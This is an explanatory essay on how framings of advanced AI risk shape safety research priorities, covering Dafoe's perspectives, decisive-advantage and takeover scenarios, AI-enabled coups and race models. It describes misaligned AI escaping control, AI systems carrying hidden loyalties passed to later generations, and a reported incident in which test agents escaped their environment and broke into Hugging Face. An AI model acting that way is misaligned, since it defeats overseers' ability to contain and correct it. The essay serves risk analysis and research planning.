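# How framings of advanced AI risk shape the priorities of safety research

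## What a framing of AI risk is and how it sets research priorities

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the field concerns existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or other lasting destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People who agree that advanced AI carries such risks still disagree about what to study first, partly because they frame the danger differently. A framing of AI risk is a view of what advanced AI is and how it causes harm. People use it to decide whom to watch, which scenarios to study and where to intervene.

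A funding decision can depend on how the funder frames AI risk. Suppose a foundation has two good applications and money for one. The first is from a team working on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The team wants to work on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence. The second is from a team that studies competition. It wants to study how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, behave when their owners have conflicting interests, or how rival states behave when each wants to get the best AI first.

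Funders pay for both kinds of work. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first 60 grants from a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project*, a page by the AI Security Institute, the government body that leads the fund. Four months later a group of funders offered up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of interacting agents behave as a group. Google DeepMind's announcement of the money, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), observed that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. The funders' own text, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, calls a focus on the safety and alignment of individual models alone "insufficient".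 Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency back both funds, so a funder can evidently take more than one framing seriously, though it must still choose where each grant goes.

Which team the foundation should fund depends on how it expects a disaster to happen. If the most likely cause is one model that acquires its own goals and escapes human control, the alignment team is working directly on the problem, while a theory of how agents trade with one another would not change that model's goals. If the most likely cause is thousands of agents that each do what their owners want but together crash a market or escalate a conflict, the alignment team could succeed completely without preventing the disaster. Suppose each team could remove a tenth of the risk from the cause it studies and none from the other. A funder who attributes four fifths of the total risk to a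 single model and the rest to interactions among agents would expect the alignment grant to reduce total risk by 8% and the competition grant to reduce it by 2%. A funder who attributes four fifths to interactions would expect the reverse, even if both funders agree about the size of the total risk and the quality of the teams.

Real projects don't always fit a single framing. The AI Security Institute describes an alignment project in which the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of advanced AI. The project is funded as alignment work, but its methods come from the study of institutions.

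### Dafoe's perspectives and the four framings

In the essay *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, discussed how priorities depend on framings of AI risk. He distinguished superintelligence, ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives, and added a lens he called structural. Four framings correspond closely to his scheme.

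In the decisive-strategic-advantage framing, the main danger is that one AI system or AI-equipped actor gains a lead in technology and other powers large enough to dominate the world. Dafoe's superintelligence perspective is slightly narrower because it centres on an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly superior to those of humans. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* are about this kind of agent.

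In the structural framing, risk often comes from incentives and institutions that push even competent, well-meaning actors towards harm. Dafoe gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change. These effects are hard to trace to the negligence or malice of any one person or group.

People who hold the ecological framing expect advanced AI to be a population of interacting systems, and they want to make the systems' joint behaviour safe. Dafoe describes some of these systems as resembling agents and others as resembling services or corporations. Collectively, with or without people, they may surpass what humans could otherwise do.

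In the general-purpose-technology framing, AI resembles electricity or computing, and its benefits and harms come from widespread use. Even mundane systems could therefore have large effects, such as reducing labour's share of income, making repression easier for governments or undermining nuclear stability. Dafoe judged this the closest of his three perspectives to the views of most economists and policy analysts.

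His central claim is that priorities should depend on which dangers a person expects. The more a person expects danger from a machine that gains a decisive strategic advantage, especially through rapid self-improvement that begins soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the cutting edge of AI and AI safety. The priority is then to find the groups most likely to build superintelligence and help them develop the best possible culture, organisation, safety expertise and infrastructure. To the extent that a person instead expects danger from an ecology of systems, a general-purpose technology or structural causes, the risk and the opportunities to reduce it are spread over more scenarios. Existing social institutions then become important both to understand and to use as means of influence, and safety researchers have more need for social scientists and policymakers.

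Dafoe considered the superintelligence perspective most illuminating when takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, is fast. It would be fast in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. If takeoff lasted only weeks, other developers, governments and markets would have little time to respond, and a great deal would depend on the few people who controlled the leading system when it began.

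The parties in this argument can agree about how dangerous AI is. Dafoe allowed that someone who starts from the ecology or general-purpose-technology perspective may conclude that the risk is comparably high. He also held that superintelligence is sufficient for existential risk from AI but not necessary, so a convincing case that no machine will ever dominate the world would not show that AI is safe. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, makes the related point that researchers across the field base their theories of what to do on differing views of how the technology will develop, who will deploy it and which governance measures are viable.

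However, beliefs about where the risk lies determine research priorities less strictly than the central claim suggests, because a given researcher may be able to do little about a large risk. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks include harms from interactions among many agents where no single agent is at fault. The company's researchers called this category much bigger than the others, but built their strategy around misuse and misalignment, reasoning that structural risks often each need their own approach. Their choice depended at least as much on what their methods could address as on which disaster they thought most likely.

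A single framing can also justify more than one kind of work. Dafoe observed that a winner-take-all race gives every developer a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Someone who fears superintelligence above all therefore has a reason to fund work on managing competition, if its findings could slow the race. Dafoe described this work and safety research as sometimes substitutes, because progress on managing competition lowers the burden on safety research, and sometimes complements, because better technical verification methods could make international agreements easier to reach.

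### Pictures of AI and lenses on causes

Three of the four framings (decisive strategic advantage, ecological and general-purpose technology) describe what advanced AI will be like. The structural framing describes how harm comes about, so it is not a rival to the other three. Its natural counterparts are explanations in terms of misuse and accident.

Misuse is harm from someone's unethical use of AI, such as using fake video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Dafoe noted that in both cases some person or group could have averted the harm through better motives, more caution or more skill, usually right before someone deployed or used the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already objected that explaining harm as misuse or accident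 tends to cover only the last step of a longer causal chain.

People disagree about where misuse ends and accident begins. A developer who releases a product knowing it may be dangerous intends no harm, but "accident" can sound too innocent for the result. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 forum post about existential risk ("x-risk"), one participant placed such negligence between the two categories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, so the word does not excuse a company that has put a product on the market. A commenter on another post pointed to the finer scale lawyers use, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

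*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, gives the clearest account of the structural framing, which it describes as a perspective that one can take on any risk. Suppose researchers publish a language model because their reputations depend on publishing, and someone else uses it to produce misinformation on a large scale. The harm is a case of misuse, but the pressure to publish is also a structural cause. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, though one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. The post also allows for some risks that fit neither of the older categories, misuse and accident. In some slow takeoff scenarios, competent people with no ill intent gradually hand over control to AI systems because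 they cannot otherwise keep up with their economic and military rivals.

A person can hold several framings at once. Someone may expect a single system to pull far ahead and also think its developer built it hastily because of a race between states. Someone else may expect AI to spread through the economy for decades before any system becomes superintelligent. According to Dafoe, one reason to combine those views is that the general-purpose-technology perspective can help people anticipate the political and economic conditions in which superintelligence would emerge. He gave weight to all three perspectives and argued for a broad portfolio of research.

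Dafoe later revised the scheme. In *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter that shares its main title with the earlier essay, Dafoe (2022) described AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, with each later description roughly a special case of the one before. The chapter no longer gave the ecology of AI systems its own heading. He also warned there against treating approaches to AI risk as conflicting, since the research needed for different risks often overlaps considerably.

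### Actors, scenarios and points of intervention

A framing of AI risk may change which actors a researcher watches, which scenarios they study and which point in the causal chain they try to alter. The effect on actors is easiest to see. If the risk is that one system or its owner may soon dominate the world, the few actors to watch are frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the governments that might direct or seize their work. If the risk comes from widespread use of AI, the actors to watch include armed forces, employers, police and ordinary customers, few of whom have ever trained a model.

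The knowledge a researcher needs depends on the scenario they study. In one of Dafoe's examples, modest improvements in satellite imagery and undersea sensors could let one nuclear power locate another's forces, and fear of a first strike could then make war more likely. No AI system malfunctions or outthinks anyone here, and a person studying this scenario has to understand nuclear deterrence and command systems, which an alignment team doesn't need to understand. Dafoe suspected that people worried about existential risk often favour the superintelligence perspective because it describes novel, concrete and direct ways humans could lose all power. Those qualities make a scenario easier to imagine and study without making it more probable.

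The remaining choice is where in the causal chain to act. *AI Systems of Concern (2023)* links accidents to the AI system, misuse to its operator and structural risks to the context. Work on the context can be practical. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the AI Security Institute announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting critical infrastructure and societal systems, such as financial markets and healthcare, as AI enters them.

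People who work on problems far from the final harm often call their target a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the concept from the philosopher Toby Ord and illustrates it with a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could push the countries involved to develop or use weapons that do. Dafoe compared the choice of target with cancer prevention, where investing in policies to reduce smoking can achieve more than investing in chemotherapy. The comparison shows that an indirect cause can be the better target, but not that any particular risk factor from AI is one, because epidemiologists have measured how smoking affects cancer rates and nobody has comparable data on existential catastrophes.

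These choices can vary independently. Suppose a company releases an unsafe model because a rival is about to release its own. An alignment researcher and a political scientist may both study this company and this release, but the alignment researcher tries to change the model, while the political scientist looks for terms on which both companies would agree to wait.

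## The decisive-strategic-advantage framing: one actor or system gets far ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether one AI project might gain such an advantage, and whether it would then form a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

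The definition concerns strategic position, not machine intelligence. Grace points out that copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if rival companies and governments each controlled some of them. The advantage also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

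An actor could also have the advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine was more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton, partly because people are averse to risk. One reader of Grace's post illustrated this with the United States just after the Second World War, when no other country had atomic bombs. The reader argued that if an attack had offered an even chance of global hegemony or destruction, the Americans would probably have refused, while a machine indifferent to risk might have accepted those odds.

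### How a small lead could become permanent

The argument that someone could get this far ahead has five steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A small lead widens.
3. The lead becomes military, cyber or economic power.
4. Rivals cannot respond in time.
5. The outcome lasts.

Developers already use AI systems to help build better ones. If the systems come to do most of the research, the number and speed of human researchers will no longer limit progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power behind leading training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms add a factor of about 3, and improvements after the main training run add roughly another factor of 3. They estimate the combined growth at more than thirtyfold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI systems contribute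 as much to research as humans do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it does now. This argument assumes that a shortage of research labour limits progress. If the limit is instead chips, electricity or slow experiments, most of the AI researchers a company adds could be idle.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes why a small lead might widen: once AI takes over AI research, whoever has the best systems also improves fastest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability doubles every six months and the leader is six months ahead, making it twice as capable as its rival. The leader then automates its research and begins to double every month. By the time the rival reaches the same threshold six months later, the leader has doubled six times and is 64 times as capable. A six-month lead is plausible, since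 Bostrom's historical examples had gaps of a few months to a few years between the leading project and the next. But the calculation assumes that the rival cannot close the gap by stealing the leader's models, hiring its staff or reading its publications.

Amadori and colleagues list ways a lead in AI could become power over others, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, coordinated drone swarms and automated industry. For all of these, the leader must first turn designs into working weapons or factories, which takes materials and time, though cyberattacks take the least.

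Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Grace's post, tried to estimate the size of this difficulty. He argued that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it the equivalent of only $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely, since inventors usually sell or lease a new technology and it spreads. A commenter replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world economy if it can overpower the armed forces, or steal faster than others can produce. Christiano thought it more likely that a government would confiscate a rich firm's assets than that the firm would get away with large-scale theft. A richer project would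 need a smaller rise in productivity, since one that started with $100 billion would reach the same $10 trillion with a hundredfold rise.

Rivals would have little time to respond because people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. But this step of the argument assumes that rivals fail to act early. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected that large powers foreseeing an intelligence explosion might monitor AI projects or take control of them, though a small project kept secret from the start could be hard to trace. A rival could also wreck the leader's data centres while they are still vulnerable, even if its own AI is less advanced.

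Finally, the outcome has to last. Empires and dictatorships have ended when rulers died, officials defected or other countries caught up. The holder of a decisive advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme and staff its army and police with AI systems that do not defect or grow old. This assumes the holder keeps control of those systems and no faction on its own side breaks away.

### Whether anyone controls the winning system

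The five steps leave open who ends up in charge. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sorted expert statements into three "doctrines", two of which expect superintelligence soon. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build it gains overwhelming power over all others. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and probably dies out or is permanently subjugated. (Believers in the remaining one, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order.)

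People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines expect a similar pace of progress and agree that an unaligned superintelligence would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree about whether developers will learn to control such a system before they build one. This technical question alone determines whether a government that wins the race gains control of the world or falls under the control of the AI.

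The extinction doctrine is wider than the decisive-strategic-advantage framing because it also includes cases in which humans gradually hand over decisions to many AI systems. Individuals can also hold views from both doctrines, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both for the hope that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one and for his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong". In September 2026 Amodei called on his own industry to slow down, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece that supports a halt.

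### A misaligned AI as the holder

If a misaligned AI gets the advantage, nobody will be able to retrain it or switch it off. Researchers who fear this outcome therefore want to solve alignment before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities while humans can still contain them, and have a way to stop development if the tests go badly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, worked mainly on technical alignment until 2023 and then turned towards policy and communications. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), treats loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon. It calls for governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. The switch would make possible a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on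 frontier AI until researchers have good grounds to believe that they can proceed without catastrophe, which might take decades.

The agenda contains about 400 research questions, and many of those about a halt concern computing power. They include how much computing power a frontier model needs, how that amount is changing, which computers inspectors would have to monitor after a halt began, and how inspectors could tell that the owners were not secretly training a new model. Another question is what companies and governments should do in the first hours of an AI emergency. A chip engineer could work on some of these questions without studying a model's goals.

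Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other scenarios. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private developers and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back one another's progress by threatening to disrupt it. The table gives their rating of each risk.

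| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not measurements. The low ratings for a halt apply only if countries succeed in setting one up, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. They also argue that sceptics about misalignment should want the off switch, because governments could use it against terrorism and geopolitical instability too.

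MIRI has kept to this position. *Loss of control*, an August 2026 article in DT Next, reports that Nate Soares, who runs the institute, called for a global agreement to slow AI development. He was responding to a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people can solve, but that the race between companies doesn't leave them enough time.

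### A state as the holder

For a government that expects to keep control of its AI, the worst outcome may be that a rival develops advanced AI first. Its priorities are to stay ahead, stop others from stealing its models and deter anyone who might overtake it. Donald Trump expressed this idea in September 2026 when he said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams.

Research for this version of the framing includes ways to measure a national lead. Barnett and Scher think a US project would be too dangerous to pursue, but they list questions its planners would need to answer, such as how the government would absorb private AI projects and how it would turn better AI into a decisive advantage. Model security is a priority because a thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, gets the finished model without paying to train it.

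*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) shares the premise that AI could give one state a monopoly on power, but argues against an open bid for it. The paper expects rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, and calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Its strategy combines this deterrent with measures to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and with investment in national competitiveness. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, maintains that no superpower would stay passive while another turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

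If they are right, rivals can respond in time, and the fourth step of the argument fails. Whether they are right depends largely on what spies can see, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they can see enough. Missile silos show up on satellite photographs, whereas a better training algorithm may exist only in a few engineers' heads and on a company's servers. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence also requires an AI project to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but not so secure that rival states can't watch and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also covers the danger of military escalation, argues that deterrence would be more likely to slow progress than to stop it permanently.

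Some American analysts have discussed such attacks in detail. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on "Superpowers and AGI", a document by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes proposed that if China were about to build artificial general intelligence first, the United States could sabotage the effort by infiltration or cyberattack, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar's reporter asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres, and how anyone would verify that a country had reached this point.

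### A small group of insiders as the holder

Even if the right country wins, a few people inside it may take the advantage for themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, said in an interview that if companies managed to stay in control of superintelligent systems, the result would be an unprecedented concentration of power "in a tiny group of people" (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*).

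*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how such a seizure of power could happen. Dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal to one person no longer needs their consent. The report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company may have enough computing power for 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of it, each working around the clock.

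The loyalty could also be secret. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army buys some of these systems as autonomous weapons. Alternatively, a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack military robots, design weapons or plan a conventional coup. They might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not intervene.

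The report proposes checks on people who already have authorised access. AI developers would add rules against assisting coups to their models' specifications, let independent teams check those models for hidden loyalties, and design security to withstand even their own senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many, though not all, of these safeguards on the way to taking over. They hope that some leaders would never consider a coup without an obvious opportunity.

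Alignment research alone wouldn't prevent this, and could even help the plotters. A model that faithfully helps its developer stage a coup is still aligned in the usual sense. Measures suited to a threat from a state can also conflict with those suited to a threat from insiders. Barnett and Scher count central control over safeguards among the advantages of a national project, while Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

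Checks on insiders may still help against misaligned AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argued that a human plotting to seize power would have to trust AI systems and could not easily use other humans to supervise them. A misaligned system could then take the power for itself.

### A few actors and a short period

Researchers watch the same few frontier developers and governments regardless of who would hold the advantage, because hardly anyone else could gain it or stop another from gaining it. Researchers who worry mainly about insiders also watch company boards, generals and heads of state, which makes the list only slightly longer.

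The dangerous period is short, running roughly from when AI can do most AI research to when nobody can challenge the leader, so preparation has to come earlier. Inspectors cannot learn to monitor the world's chips in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and Davidson and colleagues say their safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. A researcher who accepts this will prefer a test that companies can use next year to a better theory that arrives in twenty years, unless a halt provides those twenty years.

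The best reason for such a narrow focus is that the loss would be irreversible and few people could prevent it. Engineers can learn from a plane crash and voters can remove a bad government, but no one could correct a permanent seizure of power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but he added that humans would have an advantage the gorillas lacked because "we get to make the first move". If a dozen executives and officials will make that move, improving one of their decisions could do more good than improving a million ordinary uses of AI.

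That reasoning shows that the stakes are high, but not that outside researchers can affect the outcome. The same few executives and officials could ignore a safety team's advice, and some of them might want the power themselves. Work on the frontier is most valuable when its results constrain those people, as a treaty with inspections would, or when they already want to use the results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree with the many others expecting superintelligence who assume that everything depends on alignment because an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems. They argue that some problems, such as a takeover by humans, may arise before there is an aligned superintelligence to solve them, and that agreements to share power may be feasible only while nobody yet knows who will win.

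### The objection that too many things must go wrong

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) records a common objection that catastrophe scenarios require a long series of conditions and fail if any one of them fails. The decisive-strategic-advantage scenario is an obvious target because it has five steps. If each step independently had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026), similarly calls for careful scrutiny of the pathways and assumptions behind precise-looking estimates of doom. It draws on its two writers' experience with predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they disclaim any special knowledge of AI.

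One reply is that the steps are not independent. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a small lead is more likely to widen, and rivals are more likely to run out of time. Suppose the first step has an even chance, and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about a 20% chance. Nobody has measured these numbers, but the calculation shows that the length of a chain is a poor guide to its probability unless one also knows how closely the steps are connected.

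Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply instead that AI is already harmful, becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated, and can cause disaster in the wrong hands even if it is itself benign. An AI could also destroy a civilisation without being able to rule it, since domination may be much harder than destruction. These points are reasons for concern about AI in general, but they don't support this framing. If disaster can happen without anyone getting far ahead, there is less reason to concentrate on whoever is in front.

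The insider version depends on fewer steps than the others. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is possible even if several companies have similarly capable systems. On this view, a group could seize one country without its AI project getting ahead of the others. The group would need the full sequence of steps only to extend its rule to the rest of the world. People who doubt that one project will get far ahead therefore still have reason to want checks on insiders.

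Christiano changed his mind about one part of the chain. In 2014 he doubted that capabilities would jump abruptly, though he agreed that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage. In a 2026 lecture series, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expected much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also thought that a swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and he argued for slowing down now.

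Christiano also thought the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to seize full control. The Breakthrough Journal essay disputes this kind of reading. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it agrees that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The attack is evidence about whether developers can contain their systems, and so about who would hold a decisive advantage. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will gain one, because a break-in at one company does not show that a lead in AI would widen or last.

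## The structural framing: incentives and institutions produce the harm

People who fear a decisive strategic advantage watch the few companies and governments that could gain one, while those who hold the structural framing study the pressures on these actors and ask whether anyone else in their position would act differently. Replacing a reckless executive achieves little if a careful one would face the same rivals and investors and make much the same choices.

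Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the difference by asking whether the risk would fall much if one agent behaved better. Misuse and accident explanations assume that it would, if a malicious user had other motives or a careless engineer took more care. A structural explanation applies where the risk would stay about the same because someone else would soon do something similar. They compared this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than what sets the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that there is a practical reason to work on the structural conditions, because many people could trigger the harm and a safety plan that relies on stopping them would have to stop all of them.

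Their historical example is the First World War. European armies planned to mobilise by rail, on schedules so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, these schedules helped start and widen a war that arose largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows only how a technology could cause harm in this way.

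### How AI and incentives affect each other

AI can change the incentives people face, and existing incentives can change how people build and use AI. AI could change incentives in nuclear deterrence, for example. A nuclear power deters attack with second-strike forces, such as missile submarines, that would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. If AI-assisted sensors exposed these forces, as in Dafoe's example, their owner would have a reason to escalate in a crisis before losing them, even if it never wanted a war. The state with the better sensors could foresee this and would have a reason to act even sooner.

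Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. An attacker would need to find almost every submarine, since one that escaped could still destroy cities, and the other side could respond to better tracking with quieter submarines or decoys. But a government that wrongly believes its forces can be tracked has the same reason to act early as if they could be. Cyber operations could create similar pressure to act early. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will want to break into one another's networks before a crisis and will escalate faster once it begins.

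A crash in early 2018 shows how incentives can make an AI system less safe. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that more and better engineers might have helped, but that Uber's internal and market pressures had also raised the risk.

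The crash fits their counterfactual less neatly than the avalanche does, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved this victim. The structural claim about the next crash is that another team under the same pressure, at Uber or at a competitor, would probably make a similar trade-off between safety and appearance.

### A race between two developers

An invented example shows how competition can produce a dangerous result that neither competitor wants. Two developers race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be hasty or cautious. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the hasty developer wins 80% of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 100 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case there is no prize and each developer loses 50. A catastrophe happens 20% of the time if the winner was hasty and 5% if the winner was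 cautious.

If both are hasty, each has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that the prize survives, which makes the expected prize 40. Each also has a 20% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 10, so the payoff is 30. The same method gives the other results.

| Choices | Payoff to each developer | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 45 | 5% |
| One hasty, one cautious | 55.5 to the hasty, 10.5 to the cautious | 17% |
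| Both hasty | 30 | 20% |

A developer does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It gets 55.5 instead of 45 against a cautious rival, and 30 instead of 10.5 against a hasty one. Both developers therefore choose haste and get 30 each, though both would prefer the 45 they would get if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one developer switches to caution, it loses 19.5 and cuts the risk only from 20% to 17%, because its hasty rival will probably win anyway. If both switch, the risk falls to 5%.

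The dilemma disappears if a hasty developer beats a cautious one only 55% of the time. Against a cautious rival, haste then has a payoff of about 37, compared with 45 for caution. Against a hasty rival, haste has a payoff of about 30, compared with 36 for caution. Race arguments are therefore weak unless cutting corners gives a developer a substantial lead.

The size of the catastrophe matters too. With the original odds, a developer who expects its rival to be cautious does best to be cautious if the catastrophe would mean a loss of more than 137.5 for each developer. A developer who expects its rival to be hasty does best to be hasty until the loss passes 700, seven times the prize, because its own caution removes only three percentage points of risk. Between 137.5 and 700, joint caution and joint haste are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other.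 The critics who say that nobody would rationally race towards their own destruction are right only if the developers can trust each other or the loss is large enough to make caution the best choice even without trust.

### What race models and experiments add

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with the first formal model of a race to the bottom in the development of superintelligence. In its own model, two states each choose to race or pause. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and technological uncertainty. A state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The paper argues from this model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The invented example also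 allows this if the catastrophe is bad enough.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes the description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of a race overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. A simple payoff table leaves out this last effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly warned that fear of China's rise in AI could feed an arms race, whether or not that rise is itself dangerous.

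Other models let the competitors choose when to act. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader and a follower decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Waiting gives them time to learn how to make it safer, but whoever waits may lose the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) was prompted by Amodei's call for his industry to slow down. It models two firms that continuously choose a speed between a complete pause and full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the firms are level, they both pause if their systems are only somewhat more capable than safety research can handle, and race if the gap is larger. If real companies behaved like this, an agreement to pause would be easiest to keep early, before the gap had grown.

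In the same model, safety research does not necessarily end the race. Under one of the model's assumptions about how danger grows with the gap, both firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as full-speed development. The two-developer example gives a similar result. If alignment researchers halve the danger from a hasty winner, from 20% to 10%, both developers still choose haste, and the gain from being hasty against a cautious rival rises from 10.5 to 22.5. But the chance of catastrophe also falls by half, a far larger improvement than one developer switching to caution would bring. Technical research can therefore be the better investment even when incentives are a large part of the problem.

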